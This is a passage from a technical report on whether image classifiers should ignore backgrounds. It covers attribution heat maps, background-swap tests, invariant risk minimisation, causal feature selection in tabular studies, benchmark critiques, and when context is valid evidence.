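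The 0.5% figure is probably too reassuring. SmoothGrad was also more faithful than the usual method, but it put 8.7% of ProtoTree's prototypes on the background. And PRP is a variant of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which a later study found to highlight conspicuous parts of a picture almost regardless of what the model had learned.

### Heat maps and conspicuous features

Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026, *Feature salience*) tested attribution methods, which give every pixel an importance score for one prediction. In a well-known success, one such method, LRP, was applied to a classifier of horses and cars and highlighted a photographer's watermark, which turned out to be more common in one class than in the other. Many people took this as evidence that attribution methods reveal what a model has learned. Clark and colleagues asked whether the watermark would have stood out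 anyway.

They made three versions of a collection of 4,800 cat photographs and 4,800 dog photographs. In the confounded version, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dog photographs and 20% of the cat photographs, always in the same place. In the balanced version, it appeared on half of each, so it carried no information about the class. The third version had no watermarks. They trained convolutional networks on each version and tested them on all three. The table gives the AUC for each combination.

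| Training pictures | Tested on confounded | Tested on balanced | Tested without watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded | 92.3% | 79.0% | 86.3% |
| Balanced | 88.7% | 88.6% | 89.2% |
| No watermarks | 84.7% | 87.1% | 89.8% |

The networks trained on confounded pictures had learned to use the watermark, since their score fell by 13 points when it no longer indicated the class. The networks trained on balanced pictures scored about the same on every test. A useful attribution method should therefore assign much more importance to the watermark in the first group of networks than in the second.

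Clark and colleagues applied five methods, including two versions of LRP, to the same test pictures with and without the watermark. They divided the average importance of the watermarked area by the average importance of the whole picture. This ratio was about 2 when the watermark was present and about 1 when it was absent, for all three groups of networks. The watermark's presence explained 45% to 67% of the variation in the ratio, depending on the method. When they compared the confounded and balanced groups alone, the difference in training explained only 2% to 3%.

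In the confounded collection, a corner without a watermark indicates "cat" just as strongly as a watermark indicates "dog". If importance scores reflected usefulness, the empty corner should also have scored high in the confounded networks, but its score was only about average.

A simple edge-detecting filter, which uses no model, produced similar maps. The researchers also repeated the experiment with the colour scale reversed, so that dark pixels had high numbers and bright ones low. The choice of scale for storing a picture is arbitrary, and the networks classified about as well as before. But two of the methods, Gradient SHAP and one version of LRP, switched from giving the watermarked area more importance than the same area without a watermark to giving it less.

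A second experiment, on 15,000 photographs of animals and 15,000 of vehicles, changed the brightness of whole pictures. Four of the five methods gave more importance to brightness in bright pictures than in dark ones, whether or not brightness had indicated the class in training.

Attribution maps may still contain some information about the model, since all five methods gave the watermark slightly more importance in the confounded networks than in the balanced ones, and one version of LRP did so visibly. The researchers tested only one standard type of convolutional network, with small pictures and default settings. They discarded the sign of each score, which might have shown that the watermark pushed the confounded networks towards "dog". The high scores from networks trained without watermarks may not be mistakes, because an unfamiliar mark can affect a network's output. The comparison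 between confounded and balanced networks is stronger evidence, because the watermark appeared equally often in the training data of both.

A heat map may highlight a cow because the cow contrasts with a plain field, so a classifier that relied on the field might produce much the same map.

### Features that cancel noise

Even a perfect attribution method would sometimes highlight a feature that has nothing to do with the label. A suppressor is a feature that is unrelated to the label but helps a model remove noise from another feature. In the simplest case, a model needs a signal s but receives two measurements,

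x₁ = s + w and x₂ = w,

where w is noise unrelated to the label. The second measurement is useless alone. But the model can recover the signal exactly as x₁ − x₂, so the best model gives both measurements equally large weights.

A watermark over a dog's face can brighten the fur by some amount w, which makes the fur harder to recognise. If the watermark continues onto the wall beside the dog, a network can estimate w from the wall and subtract it from the face. The network then depends on the watermark and on a piece of the wall without using either as evidence for "dog". Attribution to the watermarked area therefore doesn't prove that the network relies on a spurious shortcut.

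Ordinary scenery could have the same role. In evening light, a white cow looks orange, and so does the ground around it. A network could use the ground's colour to correct the cow's colour, even if the type of ground were uncorrelated with the type of animal. A designer who masked the ground because an explanation marked it as important would remove a useful correction.

Clark and colleagues warn that "correcting" a model of this kind is unnecessary and might make it less accurate. Their balanced networks had no shortcut to remove, as the stable scores in the table show. But the experiment doesn't establish that those networks used the watermark as a suppressor. They gave it less importance than networks trained without watermarks did, and suppression should have had the opposite effect.

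### Weight on background pixels

In *Measuring the Effect of Background on Classification and Feature Importance*, Sielemann, Barner and colleagues (2025) question the common assumption that a healthy classifier puts little weight on the background. They generated artificial images of 82 German traffic signs so that they could control the background exactly. In the correlated datasets, each sign appeared where German traffic rules make it most likely, such as a wildlife warning in the countryside. In the uncorrelated datasets, the background was random. They trained three networks on each dataset and used the attribution methods Kernel SHAP and Grad-CAM to estimate how much of the importance lay on the sign.

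With Kernel SHAP, the share on the sign was usually higher after training on random settings, as expected, but the differences were small. For one network, it was 65.9% with random settings and 63.3% with correlated ones. Grad-CAM gave the opposite order for the same network, with 54.7% for random settings and 58.7% for correlated ones.

Changing the task had a larger effect. When that network learned only the triangular signs instead of all 82, the share on triangular signs rose from 58.3% to 65.7%. Sielemann and colleagues suggest that a network has to compare a sign with its background to see its shape, and that this is unnecessary when every sign has the same shape. Having only 25 classes may also have contributed. The test pictures were the same, so their conspicuous features can't explain the change. This is some evidence that attribution can respond to what a network has learned, at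 least with Kernel SHAP.

If the suggestion about shape is right, weight near the edge of a sign indicates good recognition. The same could apply to the outline of a cow's horns against the sky. A score that counts any weight on background pixels as a fault would penalise a network for finding the outline.

The extra weight on the background did little harm in this experiment. Networks trained with correlated settings lost at most about 0.1 percentage points when the settings became random, and every score stayed above 99%. On pictures with correlated settings, they did slightly better than networks trained with random settings. But the task was so easy that the networks hardly needed the background, and knowing whether a sign stands in a town or in the countryside rules out only some of the 82 classes. The result shows that weight on the background can be harmless, but little about how often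 it is.

### Changing the background

A more direct test is to change the background and see whether the prediction changes. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026), which swaps backgrounds in order to train classifiers, divides a picture x into an object x ⊙ m and a background x ⊙ (1 − m), where m is the object's mask. For a test, we can keep the object and take the background from another picture x′, after removing any object from it:

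x_new = x ⊙ m + x′ ⊙ (1 − m).

If the classifier labels x "cow" and x_new "camel", the change outside the cow caused the difference, whatever the heat map showed. The same test works for a prototype network. If the similarity to the horn prototype falls from 4.6 to 0.7 when sand replaces grass, the horn's embedding contains information about the grass.

The watermark experiment shows the advantage of such a test. Changing which pictures had watermarks produced a gap of many AUC points between the confounded and balanced networks, even though their attribution maps were nearly indistinguishable.

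Sehwag and colleagues call a classifier background-invariant if switching backgrounds doesn't affect its accuracy. Counting how many individual answers change is also useful, because accuracy can stay the same if some wrong answers become right and some right ones become wrong. The test needs a control for damage from cutting and pasting, such as the same-class backgrounds that Xiao and colleagues used. It also covers only the backgrounds tried, so a classifier that passes with sand and snow may still fail with water. A heat map can suggest which backgrounds to try.

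Swapping the background can change a classifier's answer even if the classifier doesn't use the background as evidence for a class. If we paste a cow photographed at sunset onto a field at noon, a network that uses the background to correct for the light will correct by the wrong amount and may misidentify the cow. The pattern of errors over many swaps can help distinguish the two cases. If the network uses grass as evidence for "cow", putting other animals on grass, but not on sand, should make it answer "cow" more often. If it uses the ground only to correct for the light, its errors should depend on whether the light on the animal matches the light on the ground.

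## When ignoring the background helps in a new environment

Swapping backgrounds can show that a classifier relies on grass to recognise cows, but not whether it would do better if it ignored the grass. That depends on where the cows will be. In another country where cattle stand in pasture, the grass still helps. The usual argument for ignoring it anyway comes from causal inference, and the most direct test of that argument so far used tabular data rather than images.

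### The invariance argument

Suppose that separate mechanisms produce the parts of a photograph of a cow. Farming practices determine whether the cow stands in a pasture or on a beach, weather determines the light, and biology gives the cow its horns. A new environment changes only some of these mechanisms. If the relation between the label and certain features depends only on the unchanged mechanisms, that relation is the same in both environments. A classifier that uses only those features should then keep its accuracy even if the background changes.

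Write Y for the label, S for the chosen features, and e and e′ for two environments. The features are invariant if

Pᵉ(Y | S) = Pᵉ′(Y | S)

for every pair of environments considered. In words, a picture with given features is equally likely to show a cow wherever someone took it.

In the strict causal version of the argument, S contains the causes of Y. Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, point out that the condition is then safe only if S contains all the causes. An unrecorded cause may vary between environments and change what the recorded ones indicate about Y. The mechanism also has to stay the same, which social scientists rarely expect. Nastl and Hardt, in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, give the example of smaller classes, which may have improved teaching in Tennessee but helped much less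 in California.

How strongly horns indicate a cow depends on how common cows are. For images, the claim that object features are invariant therefore also assumes that class frequencies stay the same, or that someone corrects for the change.

Accuracy can fall even when the condition holds, because features can keep their meaning but be visible less often. If fog hides more of the animals in the new environment, a classifier that uses shape will make more mistakes, even though every clear outline still means what it did before.

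The argument does provide a guarantee about the worst case. Let f be any predictor, Q a possible new environment, and error(f, Q) the average error of f there. If new environments can change the features in any way but never the mechanism that produces Y from its causes, then the causal predictor f* satisfies

error(f*, Q) ≤ min over f of [max over Q′ of error(f, Q′)]

for every such Q. No other predictor has a lower worst-case error. But the formula compares worst cases only, and a predictor with a terrible worst case may be better in the environment that actually occurs. Nastl and Hardt's own simulations, like earlier ones, found that causal features gave the best accuracy only after a strong shift.

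### Invariant risk minimisation

Early methods based on this idea tested sets of named variables to find an invariant set. This doesn't work for photographs, which consist of pixels rather than named features such as "horns" and "grass". In 2019, Arjovsky and colleagues proposed invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which learns the features and tests their invariance at the same time.

Invariant risk minimization (IRM) needs training pictures from several environments. It looks for features Φ for which the same final classifier is best in all of them. If grass is a more reliable sign of cows in one country than in another, a classifier that uses grass should give it more weight in the first country, so no single classifier is best in both. Leaving grass out of Φ removes this conflict.

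Checking every possible final classifier would be too slow, so the practical version minimises

Σₑ [Rᵉ(Φ) + λ Dᵉ(Φ)²].

Here Rᵉ is the average error in environment e, and Dᵉ is the rate at which that error changes when all the classifier's scores are scaled slightly up or down. If scaling would reduce the error, the classifier is too confident or not confident enough in that environment. The constant λ sets the weight of the penalty.

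Arjovsky and colleagues tested IRM on coloured pictures of handwritten digits, with the task of separating low digits from high ones. They flipped a quarter of the labels, so a classifier using only the digit's shape could be right at most 75% of the time. Colour agreed with the label 80% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other, but only 10% in the test. An ordinary network relied on colour and scored about 17% in the test, while IRM scored about 67%.

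This result led to a large literature, but IRM has not worked as well as first hoped. One objection is that it depends on varied training environments. If grass accompanies cows equally often in all of them, the data don't show that the link could break, so IRM has no basis for ignoring the grass. Nastl and Hardt cite work by Rosenfeld and colleagues that identified major failure cases of IRM, and several later methods were designed to fix them.

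The penalty also doesn't distinguish useful invariant features from useless ones. If cows are equally common in every environment, a classifier that gives every picture the same probability of "cow" satisfies the condition perfectly. Only the error term rewards informative features, and a large λ can outweigh it.

The most damaging evidence came from Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, two of IRM's inventors. In 2020, they compared many methods for generalising to new environments on several image datasets. None, including IRM, consistently beat ordinary training, which pools all the pictures and minimises the average error.

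### When the background is still the better guide

A small example shows why ordinary training can work better than ignoring the background. Suppose cows and camels are equally common, and a classifier has two clues. The animal's shape indicates the right class in 80% of pictures everywhere. The background indicates the right class in 95% of the training pictures and in a share p of the pictures from the new place. Within each class, errors in the two clues are independent.

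The choice between background and shape matters only when the two disagree. In training, the background is right and the shape wrong in 0.95 × 0.20 = 19% of pictures, and the reverse happens in 0.05 × 0.80 = 4%. The most accurate classifier on the training pictures therefore follows the background. It is right on 95% of pictures in training and on a fraction p of pictures in the new environment. A classifier that follows the shape is right on 80% in both, so the background classifier does better in the new environment whenever p is above 0.80.

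Ignoring the background therefore helps only after its link to the label has weakened a good deal. If p falls to 0.85, the background is no longer a stable feature, but a designer who removed it would still lose five points.

The shape classifier does have the better worst case. Its accuracy never falls below 80%, while the background classifier would get every picture wrong if all the cows stood on sand and all the camels on grass. Suppose the classifier will serve ten places, with p at 0.9 in nine of them and 0.1 in the tenth. The background classifier would average 82% accuracy, slightly above the shape classifier's 80%, but would reach only 10% in the tenth place. Whether such low accuracy in one place is acceptable depends on what the classifier is for.

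Real classifiers can also use the background only when the shape is hidden. Suppose the shape is clear in 60% of pictures, where it is always right, and hidden in the other 40%, where a classifier that uses only shape has to guess. That classifier is still right 80% of the time. But the classifier that does best in training now follows the shape when it is clear and the background when it isn't. If the background is right with probability p in the new place, this classifier's accuracy there is 0.6 + 0.4p, which is better than shape alone whenever p is above 0.50.

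| p, share of new pictures where the background is right | Shape only | Background only | Background when shape is hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 80% | 95% | 98% |
| 0.80 | 80% | 80% | 92% |
| 0.50 | 80% | 50% | 80% |
| 0.20 | 80% | 20% | 68% |
| 0 | 80% | 0% | 60% |

Trained networks probably fall between the last two columns, because in Xiao and colleagues' tests, ordinary backgrounds rarely turned a right answer into a wrong one, but specially chosen backgrounds often did.

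How the classifiers compare also depends on the choice of score. On the Waterbirds test set, where p is 0.5, the first and last classifiers in the table would have the same average accuracy. But on pictures with a mismatched background, the last one is right only 60% of the time, compared with 80% for shape alone. The shape classifier would therefore score 20 points higher on worst-group accuracy.

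### A test on tables of data

In 2024, Nastl and Hardt tested whether predictors built on causes generalise better. They used 16 prediction tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics, such as predicting whether a person has diabetes or will vote. The data were tables with a row for each case and a column for each feature. Each dataset was divided into domains, which correspond to environments in this report. In the diabetes task, the domains were racial groups. The researchers trained models on some domains and tested them on another.

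Each task's features were sorted using published research and expert advice. A feature counted as causal only if it almost certainly influenced the outcome and it was hard to argue that the outcome influenced the feature. For diabetes, the causal features were sex, education, former smoking and marital status. A wider set of "arguably causal" features also included those with uncertain or two-way effects, such as obesity, which can lead to diabetes, while diabetes treatment can cause weight gain. High blood pressure and heart disease counted as anticausal because diabetes raises the risk of both.

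They then trained about 42,000 models of many kinds on the different sets of features. In all 16 tasks, models trained on all the features had the highest accuracy in both the training domains and the new one, allowing for statistical error. Models trained on the arguably causal features came next, and those trained on the causal features came last.

Some of this is due more to missing information than to causation. The causal sets were often tiny. For predicting death in hospital, they contained 5 of 7,491 features. In 7 of the 16 tasks, the models trained on causal features did little more than predict the most common outcome, so almost any additional features would have helped them. The arguably causal sets are a fairer comparison because they were much larger, and they didn't beat the full set either.

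If causal features were weak but stable, models that used only causal features should at least have lost less accuracy in the new domain than models that used all the features. In seven tasks they lost significantly more. They lost less only when predicting hospital deaths, and in that task they were predicting the most common outcome.

Anticausal features, which are effects of the outcome, were also useful. Five tasks had features that were clearly of this kind. Alone, they predicted no better than a constant guess in the training domains, and in two tasks they did extremely badly in the new domain. But adding them to the causal features improved accuracy in the new domain in all five tasks.

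Nastl and Hardt also checked whether they had misclassified some features. They dropped or added features one at a time, and drew 500 random subsets for each task. Almost none beat the full set. The exceptions all came from a task that predicted whether a student would answer a question correctly, where leaving out the skill being tested improved accuracy in the new domain. That skill is one of the clearest causes in the study, so the exceptions don't support the view that causal features transfer better.

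Automatic methods did no better than selecting features by hand. On the eight tasks with enough training domains, IRM and four related methods never beat ordinary models trained on the arguably causal features. Causal-discovery algorithms rarely identified any causes. One listed the number of weeks a person had worked in the past year as a cause of unemployment, though it is more plausibly a result.

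One explanation Nastl and Hardt offer is that the domains may differ mainly in how often each kind of case occurs. If people with the same features have the same chance of diabetes in every domain, the best prediction for each person is also the same across domains. The model that comes closest to those predictions in training, using all the available features, will then also be best in other domains.

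### What tables can tell us about pictures

These results apply only partly to images. Excluding features made the tabular models much weaker, but early masking did not reduce the accuracy of Aniraj and colleagues' fully trained bird classifiers on ordinary photographs. The designer of a bird classifier may therefore be able to provide the same guarantee with little loss of accuracy.

The word "causal" also covers different features in the two settings. Nastl and Hardt use it in the strict sense, in which horns are anticausal, like high blood pressure in the diabetes task. They found that anticausal features improved accuracy in new domains, which, if anything, favours using horns. This finding does not support using only strictly causal features, which would mean keeping the pasture and dropping the cow's own features.

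Image backgrounds can also change more than survey data, because a beach has almost nothing in common with a pasture, while two groups of survey respondents are alike in most respects. Nastl and Hardt leave other types of data to future work, and they mention promising results for causal methods on two image tasks, one of which uses the camera-trap photographs of Beery and colleagues.

Nastl and Hardt accept that the theory is valid but doubt that real datasets meet its assumptions, and they ask its supporters to produce datasets on which causal methods succeed. This demand for evidence does carry over to designers of image classifiers who cite invariance as a reason to remove backgrounds.

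### Did the features really stay the same?

Machlanski and colleagues replied in 2025 by re-examining three of the datasets in which causal features had done worst. For each feature, Nastl and Hardt had plotted the concept shift, which is how much the feature's relation to the outcome changed between domains. They had classed many of the features with the largest shifts as causal or arguably causal. In predicting income, for example, birthplace and race shifted strongly. Many non-causal features hardly shifted.

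Machlanski and colleagues conclude that either the causal labels were wrong or unrecorded causes interfered. In both cases, the invariance condition failed for the causal features and held for many of the other features, so it isn't surprising that models using all the features performed best.

They also simulated the opposite situation. An outcome y depended on a causal feature x and a group of other features r according to

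y = ax + s(b · r) + noise,

where a and b were fixed. In training, s was 1. When s was still 1 in the test, linear models with all the features predicted better than models with x alone. When s changed to −1, so that the relation between r and y reversed, the models with x alone predicted better.

The test covered only these two values, but the formula also gives the errors for values between them. If x and r are unrelated and average zero, a model trained on all the features makes an extra squared error proportional to (s − 1)² in the new environment, and a model trained on x alone makes one proportional to s². The model trained on all the features therefore has the smaller error whenever s is above ½. As in the cow example, the unstable features can become much less useful before dropping them reduces the error.

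The simulation supports a claim about stability more than one about causation. In the formula, r contributes to y in the same way as x, and the only difference between them is the change in s. If x had changed sign instead, keeping only r would have been better, regardless of which feature was called causal.

Machlanski and colleagues also criticise the original study for not checking whether features were stable before using them. This is a fair criticism of a test of invariance. But a designer who selects features by checking their stability needs to know which ones are causes only to guess how they will behave in environments where there is no data.

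### Tests in which context never misleads

Another reply is that the tests are at fault. Researchers often train many models and plot each one's accuracy in the training environment against its accuracy in a new one. On many datasets the points lie close to a rising line, so the models that are most accurate in the training environment are also most accurate in the new one. This pattern, known as accuracy on the line, seems to show that spurious correlations do little harm. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that it instead shows a fault in the datasets, which contain no shift that would make the correlations harmful.

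The cow example shows how the line arises. Imagine a set of classifiers that each follow the background in a share w of pictures and the shape in the rest. Their accuracy is

0.80 + 0.15w in training, and 0.80 + (p − 0.80)w in the new place.

If p is 0.9, the classifiers that more often follow the background score higher both in training and in the new place, and the line rises. If p is 0.5, they score higher in training but lower in the new place, and the line falls. We would expect a rising line where following the background still helps.

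*On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, an earlier workshop paper by some of the same researchers (Salaudeen et al.), gives a condition for a useful test. The non-causal correlation must reverse in the new environment or become much noisier. According to Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), the researchers found accuracy on the line in many image datasets from DomainBed and WILDS, two widely used collections. *Spawrious* (2023) gives an example from WILDS, a set of satellite images in which the mix of labels differs between African and other regions. The test images differ from the training images mainly in being several years newer, so the correlation between region and label never reverses.

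When the correlation does reverse, ordinary training can fail badly. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) added artificial correlations to medical data and reversed them in the test data. When the correlation was extreme, ordinary models did worse than chance, and methods designed for new environments did significantly better. With weaker correlations, those methods did only slightly better. Even in the extreme cases, they did far worse than a model trained on data without the correlation, which shows that they still relied on it heavily.

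Genetics provides less artificial evidence. *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning* (2015) predicted one gene's activity from that of others after an intervention on one of the predicting genes. That gene usually remained a good predictor if it was a cause of the target, but otherwise its relation to the target could change dramatically. In those cases, models restricted to an invariant set of genes made less severe mistakes than models trained on the pooled data. The researchers made these cases harder by picking ones where the intervened gene and the target were strongly correlated, so the study doesn't show how often such failures occur.

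Average accuracy may hide similar failures on photographs. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched standard test sets for groups of pictures on which models that did better in training did worse, and found some that covered more than half of a test set. MIT IMES's *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* gives an example from chest X-rays, where models that made better diagnoses overall did worse on patients with an enlarged central chest cavity.

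A search for subsets that break a pattern will tend to find some by chance, so subsets with a recognisable medical or visual meaning are better evidence than large ones. The finding still weakens the case for trusting the line, because real networks differ in how well they recognise shapes as well as in how much they use backgrounds. Better shape recognition raises accuracy everywhere and can produce a rising line even when using the background causes errors on some of the pictures.

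These replies explain why causal methods so often fail to win on standard tests, but they don't establish that the methods would win in practice. A test set chosen because a correlation reverses in it will favour classifiers that ignore the correlation, and one chosen because the correlation holds will favour classifiers that use it. Neither kind of test set measures how often reversals happen. The final version of *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* recommends datasets built around natural interventions, such as a pandemic, which would at least show reversals that nobody designed.

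The comparison also depends on whether one looks at the average environment or the worst. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) found that its causally motivated method was competitive with others on average across real environments but better than all of them in the worst one, which is the pattern the guarantee predicts.

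### What a few training environments can establish

Vuong, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *Why Domain Generalization Fail?*, explain the success of ordinary training differently. They ask which conditions are necessary, and which are sufficient, for a classifier to be the best possible in every environment.

Such a classifier must obviously be the best possible in each training environment. Under their assumptions, this becomes enough if one of three further things is true:

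- The network's features depend only on the causal factor, and not on anything like the background.
- The training environments together contain every combination of causal and background factors.
- The classifier remains the best possible after every alteration of the pictures that leaves the causal factor alone, such as a change of background.

Masking is meant to achieve the first, IRM is meant to achieve the second, and Chang and colleagues approximate the third with altered training pictures. Nobody can verify any of the three with only a handful of training environments, so a method can only push the network toward them.

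Vuong and colleagues argue that this push can do damage, because there is another condition that every successful classifier must meet. Its features must keep all the information about the causal factor. Write g(X) for the network's features of picture X, g_c(X) for ideal features that capture only the causal factor, and I for mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. The condition is

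I(g(X), g_c(X)) = I(X, g_c(X)).

A method that removes every feature whose frequency differs between environments may remove useful ones. If cows are mostly brown in one country and mostly black and white in another, the method may discard coat colour along with the grass, even though coat colour helps to tell a cow from a camel. A mask that cuts off a cow's horns also loses useful information. Vuong and colleagues connect keeping such information with the success of ensembles, which combine several networks or average their internal weights, and which beat ordinary training more reliably than the causal methods do. Combining networks plausibly helps because one may keep information that another has lost.

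This is a useful warning for anyone who removes backgrounds, but the theory's assumptions exclude the hardest case, in which the picture doesn't show clearly what the object is. The theory assumes that the label depends only on the causal factor and some independent noise, and that two different causal factors can't produce the same picture unless they imply the same probabilities for the label. A distant brown blur that could be a cow or a camel breaks the second assumption. When both assumptions hold, the background provides no further information about the label once the network has recognised the animal, so ignoring it loses no useful information. In the example with hidden shapes, the background is useful because the shape is sometimes missing.

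### Choosing with a few pictures from the new place

So far we have assumed that the designer knows nothing about the new environment. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, 2026) considers a designer who has a few labelled examples from it. According to the paper, invariant methods often do worse than ordinary training because the available environments usually don't reveal which features are invariant, and because even a correctly identified set of invariant features may predict the outcome poorly.

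Their main example is a simplified model of skin cancer with two causes, x₁ and x₂, and two symptoms, x₃ and x₄. The outcome y is the sum of the two causes plus noise, and each symptom is y plus its own noise. Every noise term has variance 1. In the new population, both causes and the symptom x₃ shift by an amount t, while x₄ behaves as before. The table gives the average squared error of three linear predictors trained on the old population.

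| Features used | Error in the new population |
|---|---|
| Both causes | 1 |
| Both causes and the stable symptom | 1/2 |
| All four features | 1/3 + t²/9 |

With no shift, using all the features is best, and it stays better than using the causes alone until t reaches about 2.4. Adding the stable symptom to the causes is better than using the causes alone at every t, and better than using all the features once t exceeds about 1.2. The best invariant predictor here includes an effect of the outcome, so restricting it to causes would double the error without making it safer.

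Methods meant to find invariant features automatically don't find these. If the two training populations differ only in x₁, the training data contain no evidence that x₃ can shift. Kostin and colleagues show that IRM then gives the same predictor as ordinary training, whose error grows without limit as t increases.

A few labelled examples from the new population can help. Kostin and colleagues train one predictor for each set of features that might be invariant, and one that uses all the features. They then fit a fresh predictor to half of the new examples and discard every candidate that differs too much from it. This protects against choosing a candidate that does worse than a predictor trained on the new examples alone. They use the other half to combine the remaining candidates into one predictor, discard those that are far from the combination, and repeat until no more are discarded.

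The number of new examples needed depends on the margin Δ, the difference between the candidates' errors in the new population. With two candidates and plenty of training data, about 1/Δ examples are enough to do as well as the better one, if its error is close to the best possible. Kostin and colleagues also prove that with many fewer examples, no method can reliably avoid an extra error of about Δ. Picking the candidate with the lowest measured error may require about 1/Δ² examples.

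In the skin-cancer model, a larger shift widens the margin, so fewer examples are needed to show that the full set of features has become unsafe. Knowing what is invariant is therefore most valuable when the shift is large. When the shift is small, the full set does better on the examples, and the procedure keeps it.

These theorems concern linear predictors with named features, and they require a minimum number of new examples that grows with the number of features. They don't apply directly to a network that learns its features from pixels, but comparing accuracies in the cow example gives similar results. If p is 0.5 in the new place, about 18 labelled pictures are enough for the expected difference between the shape and background classifiers to reach two standard errors. It takes about 100 if p is 0.9 and about 3,000 if p is 0.82, though at 0.82 the wrong choice lowers accuracy by only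 two points.

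## When the task makes context legitimate evidence

In the examples so far, the setting changed but the labels did not. A classifier trained to tell cows from camels still had to do so on the beach. The broader claim that classifiers which avoid backgrounds generalise better across classification tasks is true only in a limited sense, because the background in one task can be the object in another. Even within a single task, the surroundings are sometimes the best evidence of what an object is.

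### Reusing a design and reusing features

A designer can adapt a background-avoiding classifier to a new task by reusing the method, for example by cropping the new pictures to their objects and training a new network on the crops. The designer can instead reuse the network, keeping the features it learned for the old labels and training only a new final step for the new labels.

Applying the method to a new dataset carries over only the decision to remove the background, so the result depends on how useful the background is in that dataset. *Robust Context-Aware Object Recognition* (Janouskova, Gavrus and Matas, 2025) compared networks trained on whole photographs with networks trained on crops. Cropping raised accuracy by 5 points for dog breeds but lowered it by nearly 3 points for fungus species. The method doesn't apply to labels such as "pasture" or "marsh", because there is no separate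 object to crop to.

Reusing the features is riskier. Suppose an ecologist has a bird classifier with early masking and wants to adapt it to name the habitat in each photograph. The reeds and sand that were background for "heron" are the very things that "marsh" and "beach" name, and the bird has become the context. But the mask blanked out the reeds and sand before the network computed anything. If M(X) is the masked picture, Z the new label and I mutual information, then

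I(M(X), Z) ≤ I(X, Z),

and no later step can recover what the mask removed.

The masked features would still contain some information about the habitat, because a duck suggests water, but this information can be unreliable. In the Waterbirds dataset, the bird is a spurious feature for the habitat task. A network that received only the bird could classify the background as water or land with 95% accuracy on the training pictures, but it would do no better than guessing on the test pictures.

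How much background information is left for a new task depends on how early the design discards it. Early masking removes it at the start, and training on random backgrounds doesn't reward the network for computing features for it. Other designs discard it later. ComFe leaves its DINOv2 network unchanged, so a new classifier built on that network could still use the patches that show reeds. PIP-Net may learn a sky prototype and give it a weight of zero for every species, but someone could train a new set of weights in which sky counts towards "open country". These are inferences from how the methods work. To test them directly, researchers could train bird classifiers with and without masks, freeze their features and compare habitat classifiers built on each.

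Avoiding backgrounds may well help when the new task concerns the same kind of object, such as telling young birds from adults. Even then, the first task determines which parts of the object the classifier keeps. ComFe classed birds' heads as background, so the patches it kept would be a poor starting point for a task about beaks. The same limit applies to Vuong and colleagues' condition that a classifier must keep all the information about the causal factor, because that factor may change with the labels.

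### When the object alone leaves doubt

Now keep the labels fixed. Write O for what a picture shows of the object and C for what it shows of the context. The context provides information about the label Y only if

P(Y | O, C) ≠ P(Y | O).

If the cow is large, sharp and in full view, the two sides are practically equal and the grass adds almost nothing. They differ when the object is small, blurred, partly hidden or looks very similar to something else.

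*Context in object detection* (Jamali, Davidsson and colleagues, 2025) reviews more than 240 papers on finding objects in pictures. It lists occlusion, blur, bad weather and small size among the conditions in which an object's own appearance is often not enough. In one example, a car's wheel is impossible to identify from its own patch of the picture but easy beside the rest of the car. In another, a vehicle, a person and a road are each nearly undetectable alone but recognizable together.

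Two examples from Janouskova and colleagues show both the value and the danger of context. A CLIP model labelled a tight crop of a car "plug" with 46% confidence, but labelled the whole picture "car" with 80% confidence. For a picture of an apple, the model labelled the crop correctly but called the whole picture "tennis ball". The researchers chose the incorrect labels available to the model, so these examples are illustrations, not measurements.

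People use context too. *Adaptive Contextual Perception* (Ying, Hase and Bansal, 2023) cites psychological research in which people relied largely on the background to identify distorted or hidden objects, although people can also recognise a clear object in an unfamiliar setting. In the paper's example, a keyboard so blurred that it looks like a white blob is easy to recognise in a picture of an office. According to Jamali and colleagues, context also makes human recognition faster and more accurate.

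One reason Bell and Wang found for calling a feature spurious is that a human would not use it. That reason is weaker for context when an object is distant or half-hidden, because a human often would use context then. Human practice doesn't settle what a network should do, though, since a person's expectations can also be wrong.

Estimates of how often classifiers need the background vary widely. Xiao and colleagues estimated about 35%, which is probably too high. In *ImageNet-Hard*, Taesiri, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) estimated only 3.25% for ImageNet. They blacked out everything outside the object's bounding box and gave a vision transformer many differently zoomed versions of each picture. A picture counted as correct if the transformer classified at least one version correctly. The transformer got 95.50% of the pictures right with the background hidden and 98.75% with it visible, and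 the difference is their estimate.

That estimate is probably too low. When a classifier is in use, no one knows in advance which zoom will give the right answer, and with one standard crop of each whole picture the same transformer was right only about 82% of the time. In some of the remaining errors, the background would probably help a classifier choose between two plausible labels.

Taesiri and colleagues also hid the objects and kept the backgrounds. Networks could then name 45.23% of the pictures correctly in at least one zoomed version, but having so many attempts at each picture inflates this figure. According to the paper, random guessing would reach 32.4% with all 324 zoom settings, and this test used about 70% of them.

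Janouskova and colleagues attribute a stronger result to the same work. They report that Taesiri and colleagues trained separate classifiers on objects and on backgrounds, and that the background classifier recognised nearly 75% of the pictures that the object classifier got wrong. If so, backgrounds are very informative about the objects that are hard to recognise alone. But the comparison in Taesiri and colleagues' appendix uses networks already trained on whole pictures, and it does not include this figure. The 75% is also surprisingly high compared with the 13.3% that networks achieved in Bersch and colleagues' test with the objects removed. Training on backgrounds, or a blacked-out box that reveals the object's size and shape, could explain part of the gap, but the figure needs confirmation.

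Ying and colleagues tested whether networks that cope with misleading backgrounds also make good use of helpful ones. They pasted objects from ten classes onto coloured backgrounds in one dataset and scenes in another, and gave each class its own usual background in training. One test paired clear objects with random backgrounds. The other kept each object on its usual background but damaged the object with effects such as blur and fog.

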